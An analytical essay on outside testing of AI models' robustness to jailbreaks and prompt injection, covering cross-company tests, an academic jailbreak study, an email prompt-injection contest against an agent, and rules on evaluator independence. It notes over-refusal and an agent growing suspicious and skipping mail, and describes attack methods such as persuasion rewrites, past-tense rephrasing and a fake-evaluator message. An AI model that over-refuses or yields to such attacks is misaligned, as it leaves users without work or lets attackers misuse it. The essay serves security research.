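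He has a commercial interest too. The essay advises companies to hire an expert or retrain their staff, and ends by advertising his courses, a certificate and private red teaming.

Vendors don't seem to have answered him directly, but they could make a reasonable case. Some of their attacks uncover flaws that the developer missed. VentureBeat reported that within days of the launch of Anthropic's Claude Cowork, PromptArmor found a way to steal users' confidential files through it. Attack tests can also help a company that hasn't yet chosen a supplier, since the success rate in one benchmark ranges from 2.4% to 91.4% depending on the model.

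Safeguards can also make attacks much more expensive. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) estimated what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four leading models reliably, and reported that the cost varied more than a hundredfold. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack FAR.AI ran, and it found no universal jailbreak for either below an estimated $14,000. Grok 4.5, which also came last in PromptArmor's ranking, was one of the two that were cheap to jailbreak. These results are good evidence that protection is not hopeless, but they help the vendors less, because the safeguards that held were the developers' own, which customers get without buying a separate filter.

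## Tests by a rival company and by outside researchers

A competitor has at least as strong a motive as a security vendor to find fault with a model, and it knows far more about how such models fail. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models, and each published its results in August.

### What the two companies found

OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 through Anthropic's public API and compared them with its own GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both companies relaxed some of the safeguards around their models, so the results don't show how well the finished products would hold up. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reported that Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access soon afterwards in a dispute over terms of use.

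Several tests examined whether models follow the instruction hierarchy, which puts the developer's rules above the user's requests. In one, testers hid a password in the system message, which holds the developer's standing instructions, and tried to extract it. Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all scored a perfect 1.000. Claude did slightly better than o3 when users tried over several turns to talk the model out of following the developer's rules. But OpenAI's red teamers had found those conversations by attacking OpenAI's own models, and the company then replayed them word for word against Claude. As with Gray Swan's stored attacks, this favours the model that the attacks weren't developed against, as OpenAI acknowledges.

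Claude did less well on jailbreaks. OpenAI put 60 forbidden questions to each model in about 20 variations and scored the most harmful tenth of the answers. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 came out slightly behind o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI's researchers read many of the failures and concluded that mistakes by the automated grader accounted for most of the gap. In one example, a landlord asked how to turn away families and disabled people without appearing to break the law. The grader passed Sonnet 4, which refused outright, but failed Opus 4, which listed lawful criteria for choosing tenants.

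One real weakness was that both Claude models would answer certain harmful questions rewritten in the past tense, as if asking about history, while o3 usually refused. Claude also seems to have resisted a few requests in less common languages because it didn't understand them, which would have made it look more robust than it was.

In a second jailbreak test, OpenAI instructed each model to act as a maths tutor and never give away the answer. The most effective prompt, which worked on all but one model, was a calm message claiming to come from a fellow tutor who was evaluating the model's teaching. Sonnet 4 without reasoning did much better than Opus 4 with it. OpenAI put its own models at a disadvantage by leaving out the developer message, an extra level of instruction that its models support and Claude doesn't. Including it raised o3's score above 0.98.

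OpenAI was harder on Claude in its summary than in its detailed findings. The summary first says that Claude "performed less well" on jailbreaks and only later mentions the grading errors. OpenAI also used the post to promote GPT-5, which it had launched earlier that month and Anthropic hadn't tested, so Anthropic's findings about OpenAI were partly out of date when they were published. But OpenAI also reported that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much easier to jailbreak than either Claude model, and that o3 gave false answers more often.

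Anthropic concentrated on misuse, flattery and self-preservation, so its half of the exercise revealed less about resistance to attack. Techzine reported that OpenAI's o3 behaved most robustly in Anthropic's tests, while Claude was cautious about misuse but regularly flattered users. Techzine grouped o4-mini with the models that more often cooperated with abuse, but Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reported that the model's results were in line with Claude's.

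### The second round that didn't happen

The companies came close to repeating the exercise, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* (September 2026). A Chinese summary of that story, 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, gives the proposed terms. Each company would have had API access only to the other's released models, and both promised not to keep the other's data. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) relays a report that the companies abandoned the deal "for unknown reasons".

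Ehsan offers some possible reasons. A tester learns where its rival's model breaks and could use the answers to train a cheaper imitation. A competitor's written warning would also be damaging evidence in court against a company that released its model anyway. The first reason is weakened by the fact that any paying customer can already probe a released model. The promise not to keep data was presumably meant to prevent imitation, but it could have made the results worse. In 2025, OpenAI's researchers had to go back and read the answers to discover that their grader was unfair to Claude.

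OpenAI's policy chief said in September that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026), but the report mentions no new cross-test. Companies can test each other's models without an agreement, as Anthropic apparently did when it included OpenAI and Meta models in its July chart. An agreement adds a second report, in which the roles are reversed, and the rival's help in switching off safeguards.

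### Fable 5 and the difference between refusing and resisting

The landlord example shows how a test can reward a model for refusing, and OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy had a similar effect. Claude gave few false answers partly because it declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions. When it did answer, its ratio of right to wrong answers on one of these tests was about the same as o3's.

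An attack success rate can hide the same thing. It is the product of two quantities:

attack success rate = share of attempts that get a reply × share of replies that are harmful

A model that never replied would score a perfect 0% but be useless. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), Nicola Franco measured both quantities for three Anthropic models. Franco, the sole author, heads the AI security laboratory at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence in Turin. He states that the study is independent of Anthropic but doesn't name a funder. His laboratory also develops HackAgent, the open-source attack software he used, so alarming results help to advertise its work.

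Franco started with 7,826 harmful requests and had an uncensored open model attack each target in two ways. In a tree search, the attacker writes several versions of a request, reads the replies and develops the most promising versions. In a persuasion attack, it rewrites the request once, for instance by appealing to authority, and gets no feedback. Five models from companies other than Anthropic then judged the apparent successes, and Franco counted only those that at least four rated harmful.

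| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate, both methods | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Attempts that got a reply | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| Harmful share of replies, both methods (calculated) | 6.3% | 4.9% | 10.7% |
| Harmful share of replies, tree search | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
| Harmful share of replies, persuasion | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

In the first row, Fable 5 looks more than twice as robust as Opus 4.8, but it returned nothing on 44% of the attempts. If it had replied as often as Opus 4.8, with the same share of harmful replies, its attack success rate would have been about 4.4%, so more than half of the improvement came from the missing replies. With the same adjustment, nearly all of the advantage disappears for tree search, but it remains for persuasion, which Franco reasonably treats as a real gain.

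This calculation is a little unfair to Fable 5. Every request in the test was harmful, so an empty reply was always acceptable. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 also answered different sets of requests, and those that Fable 5 answered may have been easier or harder to exploit. The study had no set of harmless requests, which would show whether Fable 5 had recognised the dangerous ones or was simply quick to stop. It's also unclear what produced the empty replies. A model that declines usually writes a sentence saying so, which would count as a reply here, so some of the empty replies may have come from a filter on Anthropic's side or a fault in the gateway that Franco used.

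The distinction matters to a buyer because a developer can easily reverse a high refusal rate. When customers complain about refusals, the developer makes the next version more willing to answer, which removes the protection the refusals provided.

### What happened at the point release

Fable 5.1 replied more often than Fable 5, to 76.4% of attempts, but this explains little of its worse score. If the same share of its replies had been harmful as with Fable 5, the rate would have been about 3.7%, not 8.19%. Most of the increase came from persuasion attacks, whose success rate over all attempts rose from 0.42% to 7.63%. A single polite rewrite, which requires almost no resources, became nearly as effective as a full tree search.

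This comparison has a serious problem, though, because Franco tested Fable 5.1 with a newer attacker, months after he tested the other two models. He argues that a stronger attacker should have raised all the success rates by a similar factor, whereas the increase was concentrated in persuasion. That assumption isn't obviously right, because a persuasion attack gets one chance and so depends on how well the attacker writes, while a tree search can make up for clumsy writing by trying again. Franco also writes that the gap between the two Fable models under tree search vanishes once he counts only replies, but his figures are 9.74% and 12.07%. He accepts that the size of the increase is uncertain and defends only its direction. He hasn't run the newer attacker against Fable 5, which would settle the matter.

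The ranking also depends partly on the judges. Fable 5 had the lowest rate no matter how many of the five judges had to agree that a case was harmful. Fable 5.1 did worse than Opus 4.8 when the threshold was three or more judges, but slightly better when it was one or two. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Pro labeled 66.5% of the cases harmful, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash labeled only 20.0% harmful. Because Gemini's rate was so low, the four-out-of-five rule usually required the other four judges to agree unanimously.

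The models also failed on different subjects. Opus 4.8 was much weaker on cybersecurity, where attacks succeeded 9.24% of the time, compared with about 1% or less for the Fable models. Persuasion and tree search together got Fable 5.1 to help with psychological manipulation 45.6% of the time, but its child safety failures under tree search were down by almost half from Fable 5's. A bank and a school could therefore sensibly choose different models from the three.

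### How long a system-card figure lasts

A system card reports the developer's tests of one version of a model with one set of safeguards. Both often change while customers keep using the product under nearly the same name. If Franco's numbers are right, anyone who used Fable 5's 2.72% to estimate the figure for Fable 5.1 would have been wrong by a factor of three. Changes can also help the customer, as Anthropic's upgrade of its browser safeguards did for Opus 4.8.

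Franco concludes that companies shouldn't carry an assessment over from one release to the next, even between minor versions. That is good advice but expensive to follow, and he abandoned one of his attack campaigns against Fable 5.1 after running out of credits. A business with less money could keep a few dozen attacks that reflect the risks it faces, add some ordinary tasks to catch excessive refusals, and run both on each new version. If the supplier still offers the old version, the business could keep using it until the results are in.

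Outside results go out of date just as quickly. By November, PromptArmor's ranking already included Fable 5.2, which Franco hadn't tested.

### Six thousand emails to an agent called Fiu

Independent tests sometimes support a developer. In February 2026 the programmer Fernando Irarrázaval gave an AI agent called Fiu an email address and invited the public to steal a secret from it. Fiu ran on Claude Opus 4.6 through OpenClaw, software for building personal assistants. The secret was in a file named secrets.env, and Fiu had a prompt of about 15 lines with instructions never to reveal the file's contents or obey commands in emails. *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News* (Irarrázaval, 2026) reports 4,000 emails from 1,600 senders in the first three days. *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Willison, 2026) reports that the total later reached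 about 6,000 and that nobody got the secret.

The $1,000 prize came from Irarrázaval, an anonymous donor and two security companies, Corgea and Abnormal AI, according to the contest's rules page, hackmyclaw (2026). Anthropic is not among the named sponsors. The result fits Anthropic's claim that its recent models are hard to hijack, and Willison thought it matched what he had seen elsewhere.

The 6,000 emails were not independent draws from the attacks Fiu might face. If they had been, the true success rate would probably be below 0.05%. One person sent 20 variations in four minutes, and Irarrázaval says most attackers tried once and left. Fiu didn't answer failed attacks, so senders couldn't learn from its replies, and the rules discouraged automated mass sending. Irarrázaval thinks a patient attacker who could exchange 20 emails with the agent would be more dangerous.

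The contest also covered only one situation, which favoured the model because the prompt named the exact file that attackers wanted. Few real users would think to name everything of value. Opus 4.5 had resisted attacks on most of the harmful behaviours in Gray Swan's 2025 contest, so a single scenario without a leak isn't surprising. Irarrázaval also didn't send the same emails to a weaker model, so we can't tell whether Opus 4.6 was strong or the attacks were poor.

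Fiu's behaviour raises the problem of refusal again. After a few hundred attacks, it began to skip emails that it judged to be likely injections, and Irarrázaval had to restart it several times. Around the 500th attack, it noted in its memory that the volume suggested a security exercise. When someone congratulated it on reaching the top of Hacker News, a technology forum, it replied that this might be an attempt to build rapport. An assistant this suspicious is hard to steal from, but it might also skip a real invoice. Nobody measured how well Fiu handled ordinary mail during the contest.

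Willison still advised against using an agent where an injection could cause irreversible damage, because 6,000 failed attempts don't prove that a more sophisticated attacker would fail too. Two months later, Rehberger published his successful attack on the newer Opus 5.

### What each kind of tester can see and publish

| | Rival company | Academic laboratory | Hobbyist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | OpenAI testing Claude | Franco | Irarrázaval |
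| What the tester could see | Claude's answers and written reasoning, with some safeguards relaxed | The text that came back through a commercial gateway | Everything his own agent read, wrote and remembered |
| What the tester published | Scores and sample conversations | Success rates by method and subject, with harmful details removed | The agent's settings, and a log of emails without their text |
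| Main practical limit | The other company's cooperation | Money for API use | Money, and Google's suspension of the email account |

OpenAI could see more of the model than the other testers could, including cases where Claude's reasoning identified an attack but its answer still gave away the password. OpenAI also had the most to lose from being harsh, since Anthropic was about to publish a report on OpenAI's models. Franco didn't need Anthropic's approval to publish an unfavourable result, although providers' terms of use can restrict this kind of testing. But he couldn't tell why Fable 5 had returned nothing for thousands of prompts, which Anthropic could probably find out from its own records.

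Irarrázaval had the least money and the narrowest test, but he watched one agent work for days and noticed it becoming lazy and suspicious. A test made of short, separate conversations would miss that change. His settings are public, so anyone willing to pay for the tokens can put a different model behind the same address and see whether it keeps the secret.

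## Rules and institutions meant to keep testers independent

Franco needed nobody's approval to publish his results on Claude, but OpenAI and Anthropic could drop their second round of mutual tests without giving a reason. Governments, professional groups and legislators have tried to make outside testing depend less on the tested company's goodwill. Most of the agreements and standards they had produced by December 2026 are voluntary. The few binding laws mainly concern catastrophes and have little to do with attacks such as a stranger hijacking a customer's agent by email.

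### Government testers

Taxpayers fund the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, so neither depends on developers for income. But neither is a regulator, and both get access to unreleased models only because developers allow it.

In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow it to test their models before and after release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says CAISI has completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed. Testing these versions is a good way to find out what a model could help a criminal do, but it doesn't measure how well the finished product resists attack. The announcement lists "voluntary product improvements" as an expected outcome of the work and doesn't mention a right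 to publish the results.

A new administration can also change the terms. CAISI signed its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, and MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that it has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. CAISI is now the industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing, which gives it a reason to maintain good relations with the companies it examines.

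OpenAI gave an example of the benefits in September 2025. CAISI had found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that browses and acts for its user. An intruder who combined them with a hijacking attack could control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The British institute had seen prototypes that ordinary testers never get, and had sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on the safeguards against biological misuse. This work made customers safer, but they learned of the flaws from OpenAI after the repair, and they cannot know how many other findings went unrepaired.

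CAISI has more freedom to test and report on open-weight models. It could download GLM-5.2 and name it in the results without anyone's agreement, whereas its post on the Gray Swan contest, which it helped analyse, didn't give results for any individual model. CAISI's instructions to study Chinese AI may explain this difference just as well as its access terms do.

Governments with smaller budgets depend on other governments as well as on companies. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that Kenya got access to AI agents through a joint government test, and that the public record doesn't show how long that access lasted or whether Kenya could renew it. A tester in that position can't easily repeat a test, even if no company has influence over it.

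### Standards for private evaluators

The AI Evaluator Forum is a group of twelve organisations that test AI systems. According to Transluce's *Governance* page, Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, founded and chairs the Forum, and the Forum's standard, AEF-1, dates from 4 December 2025. AEF-1 comes with a checklist for evaluators to complete. It covers payment only indirectly, by requiring that the company under test have no organisational or financial control over the evaluator. Evaluators must also disclose conflicts of interest. The standard binds only those who adopt it. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, used it for a May 2026 report on frontier risks.

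*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) points out gaps in the standard. The checklist question covers only staff who "simultaneously work" for the developer or its direct competitors, so someone who left the developer last month or has a job offer from it can truthfully answer no. The scientific journal PNAS, by comparison, counts competing interests from the previous 48 months. In METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic, the checklist answer was no even though one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job.

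Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosures for this, so METR did tell readers about the talks even though the specific question hadn't required it. Disclosure lets readers discount a finding, but keeping that person off the assessment would have removed the temptation.

A second gap matters more in a market where companies advertise their lead over named rivals. AEF-1 bars the company under test from controlling the evaluator, but it only requires disclosure of a competitor's stake. In November 2026 OpenAI named Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, as one of its embedded assessors, outsiders who work inside the developer. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in 2025. There is no evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire, and it may have sold its stake. American heart specialists have a stricter rule for the panels that write their treatment guidelines. An expert with ties to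 the maker of a competing drug may join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations those ties affect.

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces close links between the Forum's members, the AI industry and charities associated with effective altruism, a movement that has put a lot of money into AI safety. This broader complaint is less persuasive, because such links are hard to avoid while most people who know how frontier developers work have worked for one. The links are still a good reason to ask for disclosure of past jobs and of donors' shares in AI companies.

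The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), sets stricter terms for embedded evaluators. Under these terms, frontier companies shouldn't own or govern their evaluators or have other significant business with them, and no payment may depend on the findings. Evaluators keep full editorial control. Companies may redact only for a limited time and only to protect such things as intellectual property, privacy and security. Gray Swan would probably fail the condition about other business, and Trajectory Labs might too.

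METR's assessment of Anthropic shows what such terms achieve in practice, though it concerned the speed of AI research, not resistance to attack. METR took no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR shared its main conclusions freely but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

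METR also disagreed publicly with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It accepted that the catastrophic risk was low but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. So METR had real control over its verdict but much less over the evidence, and readers can't check most of its reasons.

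### Audits and the White House accord

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026 to push for outside audits of frontier developers. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) reports that AVERI is also working on auditing standards. AVERI's main proposal is a scale of four assurance levels. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* describes the first level as roughly current practice, in which outsiders do limited tests with restricted access. The fourth would be strong enough to support an international treaty.

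The scale is not binding, and it mainly addresses access, where most current tests are weakest. AVERI has taken donations from employees of AI companies and from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which certifies AI agents and so gains if audits become normal. Donations from individual employees give their employers no obvious influence over AVERI, but an institute that writes standards for auditors needs to follow the strictest of those standards in its own funding.

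In September, the White House took up the idea of outside assessment, and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The accord leaves out who may conduct the assessments, what independence requires and how to handle conflicts of interest, according to *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026). A developer could therefore comply with the accord even if the firm assessing its controls had also designed them.

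Desai's criticism is right, though she runs a company that sells accredited AI assurance and so benefits if buyers insist on accreditation. The accord commits companies to hiring someone, and Anderson's account of the Common Criteria laboratories describes what can happen when the vendor chooses whom to hire. Desai also describes a scheme that comes closer to what a buyer of agents needs. It combines a standard security audit with AIUC's certification, which includes technical tests of AI agents, repeated every quarter. Quarterly tests would at least limit how out of date a result could become, though the company under test presumably still pays for them.

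### Permission to attack

Researchers who have no agreement with a company have the most freedom over what they publish, but they risk losing access. Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 forbids bypassing its safeguards without authorisation, for example by jailbreaking or prompt injection. Google's terms of May 2024 forbid both except in the company's own testing programmes. OpenAI's terms forbid bypassing its safety measures. Read literally, these rules cover much of the outside testing in this field. Companies seldom enforce them against well-known researchers, but a doctoral student whose project depends on one account can't count on the same treatment.

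In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre of MIT and colleagues proposed legal and technical protections for people who test AI systems in good faith and follow the rules for reporting flaws. Companies would promise not to sue these people or suspend their accounts. A company can't easily tell a researcher from a criminal by their prompts, so Longpre and colleagues suggested that universities or other trusted bodies vet researchers in advance, and that suspended researchers have a right to appeal.

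More than 350 people signed a letter in support. OpenAI had widened its own legal protection to cover some research on model safety after seeing an early draft, though the exact scope remained unclear. Such promises bind a company only to what it has written down, and most cover software flaws more clearly than jailbreaks. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* reports that speakers at a later workshop made the same request.

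American law has not filled the gap. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office considered an exemption for researchers who bypass technical locks on AI systems to study bias and other harms. It recommended against one, largely because the researchers' difficulties came from companies' terms and account bans rather than the copyright rule, so an exemption would not have restored their accounts.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposed a standard form for reporting flaws, disclosure programmes at every major developer that cover more than software bugs, and a central body to pass reports to everyone affected. The central body matters because attacks that beat Claude often work on other companies' models too. A researcher who reports such an attack only to Anthropic leaves other companies' customers exposed, and a strict nondisclosure agreement, like the one in OpenAI's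 biology bounty, can prevent the researcher from warning anyone else.

### What the laws require

| Law | Status in December 2026 | What it requires on outside testing | Harm it mainly covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | Act binding; Code voluntary | Under the Code, outside evaluation of the riskiest models, with exceptions | Large-scale "systemic" risk |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Developers must publish how they use outside evaluators | Catastrophic risk |
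| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Similar disclosure | Catastrophic risk |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting duties since September 2026; the rest from December 2027 | Outside assessment for some product types only | Ordinary product security |

The European Code goes furthest. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them against attack, and signing the Code is one way to show compliance. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test a model for systemic risk before release. A company is excused if the model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed, or if it searched and found no suitable evaluator, for instance after a public call open for 20 business days. The second exception could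 apply often if few evaluators qualify. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents the results of a workshop on how to define evaluators' qualifications and independence.

The Code also contains something close to Longpre's safe harbour. After release, signatories must give a suitable number of outside evaluators free access to the model, and may not take legal action against them or cut off their access in retaliation for what they find or publish. Evaluators must in turn avoid misusing user data or endangering the public, and follow the company's disclosure procedure, which can't normally delay publication by more than 30 business days. Of the five independence questions, the Code deals with publication and access better than any other rule here. But the developer still chooses the evaluator for the test before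 release, and usually pays them.

The European Commission can also examine models itself. The Act mentions access through APIs and other technical means, such as source code. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for AI regulation, says in its comments on a draft rule that the draft extends this to model weights, the systems that host them, and every level of access that a developer gives its own employees. With those powers, the Commission could find out why a model returned nothing to thousands of prompts, which Franco could not do.

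SB 53, a disclosure law, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework, describe how they use outsiders to assess catastrophic risks, and follow what they have published. It doesn't require them to use outsiders. A draft of the bill required yearly independent audits starting in 2030, but legislators removed that requirement.

How much the law requires therefore depends on how each company words its framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one framework 25% for having outsiders repeat its evaluations. That framework's wording matches OpenAI's of April 2025. It provides for outside tests of safeguards "if we deem that a deployment warrants" them and if good testers are available, so a company could keep the commitment for years without commissioning any tests.

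SB 53 has still given critics a legal basis for challenging AI companies. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing a coding model without safeguards that its framework called for. OpenAI denied it. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company in the law's top category, so the embarrassment probably matters more than the fine.

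New York rewrote the RAISE Act, which nobody has used yet, to follow California's law closely while requiring faster incident reporting and creating a new state office to oversee developers.

These laws cover jailbreaks that help someone make a weapon, and therefore safeguards like Constitutional Classifiers. They hardly cover prompt injection. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. An agent that forwards a firm's contracts to a thief falls far below that threshold. The Cyber Resilience Act is more relevant to prompt injection, because it requires makers of software sold in the EU to design it securely and report flaws that attackers are exploiting. It probably applies to a coding agent that customers install on their own machines. But makers of most products may assess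 their own compliance, and the act doesn't require them to publish an attack success rate.

*The strongest AI bills yet*, an article in the newsletter Transformer, describes the three main proposals before Congress in early December. None of them is law. Each would set up government evaluations and let officials block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers of advanced models to get approval before release. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties. Depending on the final wording, that liability could cover harm from some hijacked agents, which would give companies a reason to measure robustness honestly even if no one reads their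 system cards.

### Does advertising law reach a false robustness claim?

Advertising law, at least in the United States, covers claims about the robustness of AI systems even though it doesn't mention AI. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a claim that is likely to mislead reasonable buyers about something that matters to their decision. Advertisers must have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it, and any tests they cite must support what they claim.

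In December 2024, the FTC accused IntelliVision, which sells facial recognition software, of claiming without enough evidence that its system couldn't be fooled by a photo or video of someone's face. IntelliVision agreed to a settlement that bars it from making such claims without competent testing. A company that advertised an AI agent as immune to prompt injection without evidence would be in much the same position.

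Most claims in this field, including OpenAI's GPT-Red figure and the zero in the Auto Mode evaluation, are harder to challenge because they accurately report the result of some test. A true figure can still mislead buyers who think it covers more than it does, but the test conditions usually appear in the same document, and a regulator would have to show that buyers missed them. Boasts such as "our most secure model yet" may be too vague to count as factual claims. Advertising law therefore works well against a company that ran no test but poorly against one that chose a flattering test.

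An American company that has lost business because of a rival's false advertising can also sue under the Lanham Act. If the advertisement relies on a test, the company can win by showing that the test doesn't prove the advertised claim. A competitor has the expertise to do this, but it would have to disclose its own test results to the other side's lawyers.

European law might matter more, because it requires an advertisement that compares a product with a competitor's to compare "verifiable" features. In a 2006 case about supermarket prices, the EU's Court of Justice held that an advertiser who leaves out the details of a comparison must tell the public where and how to examine them. Anthropic's charts name OpenAI's and Meta's models and rely on attacks that Gray Swan keeps private. It's an open question whether publishing the method would be enough if the attacks stay private. If a court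 decided that it wasn't, developers would have to release more data or stop naming their rivals, and it would be easier to stop naming them.

### Payment, secrecy and the cost of access

Auditors paid by developers face the same pressure as any other supplier, so critics doubt that more audits will produce more honesty. Reformers reply that developers don't have to pay testers directly. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies contribute to a common fund. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would recruit the founding members and provide the initial funding.

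A pooled fund would stop any single company from punishing a tester, but testers would still depend on the industry if its own association ran the fund. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes putting a separate body in charge of accreditation and funding. Its claim that safety evidence rests "entirely" on companies and the vendors they select is too strong, since no developer selected CAISI, Young or Rehberger to produce their findings. The proposal still addresses a real weakness in the paid tests. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) likewise treats collecting the money and distributing it as separate problems. Distributing it is harder, because accreditation alone would let developers pick the most lenient tester, as vendors could under the Common Criteria.

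A company can also put pressure on testers by controlling their access. METR took no fee from Anthropic, but it can't do another assessment of this kind unless Anthropic grants it access again. Bak-Coleman regards future access as a source of leverage that AEF-1 can't remove. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends rotating evaluators so that no one gets too comfortable, and warns against letting the developer control their notes. Rotation also means that a tester expects to leave anyway, which weakens the threat of not being invited back. The European ban on retaliation is a stronger protection on paper, but a company can nearly always find another reason not to renew an arrangement.

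Secrecy is easier to justify when publishing attacks could help criminals or spoil a benchmark. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends as much transparency as possible by default, including enough detail for others to repeat a test where feasible, but makes an exception for sensitive material. UK AISI summarises this exception as "selective disclosure", which covers jailbreak techniques and data on weapons.

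Companies now keep more secret than that exception would allow. It wouldn't let them withhold the number of entries and wins in a bounty, or a contest's verdicts with the attacks removed. Anthropic justified its redactions from METR's assessment on the grounds that other developers might gain an advantage. That may be a fair commercial reason, but it has nothing to do with keeping attacks from criminals. Permanent secrecy also weakens security, because customers of other models that an attack works on never hear about it. A delay like the Code's 30 business days gives developers time to repair a flaw and still lets the public find out.

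The last objection is that deep access is expensive and risky. Staff have to spend time on interviews and supervision, and outsiders who can see model weights or training data might leak them. The financial cost is modest for a large developer. Bot Mutiny reports that METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people at Anthropic for just over eleven weeks, or about half a person-year. The cost would be much harder for a start-up to bear, and Desai warns that an assurance process too expensive for smaller firms would leave gaps in the market. Companies can manage the security risk with measures they already use for their own staff, such as company-owned devices and activity logs.

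The objection mostly doesn't apply to prompt injection. Rehberger, Young and Cisco all tested products or models that anyone could get. They would have learned more about why the attacks worked if they'd had privileged access, but they didn't need it to show that the attacks worked. A developer could get a good deal of outside evidence about ordinary product security by changing its terms of service and giving researchers some free credits.
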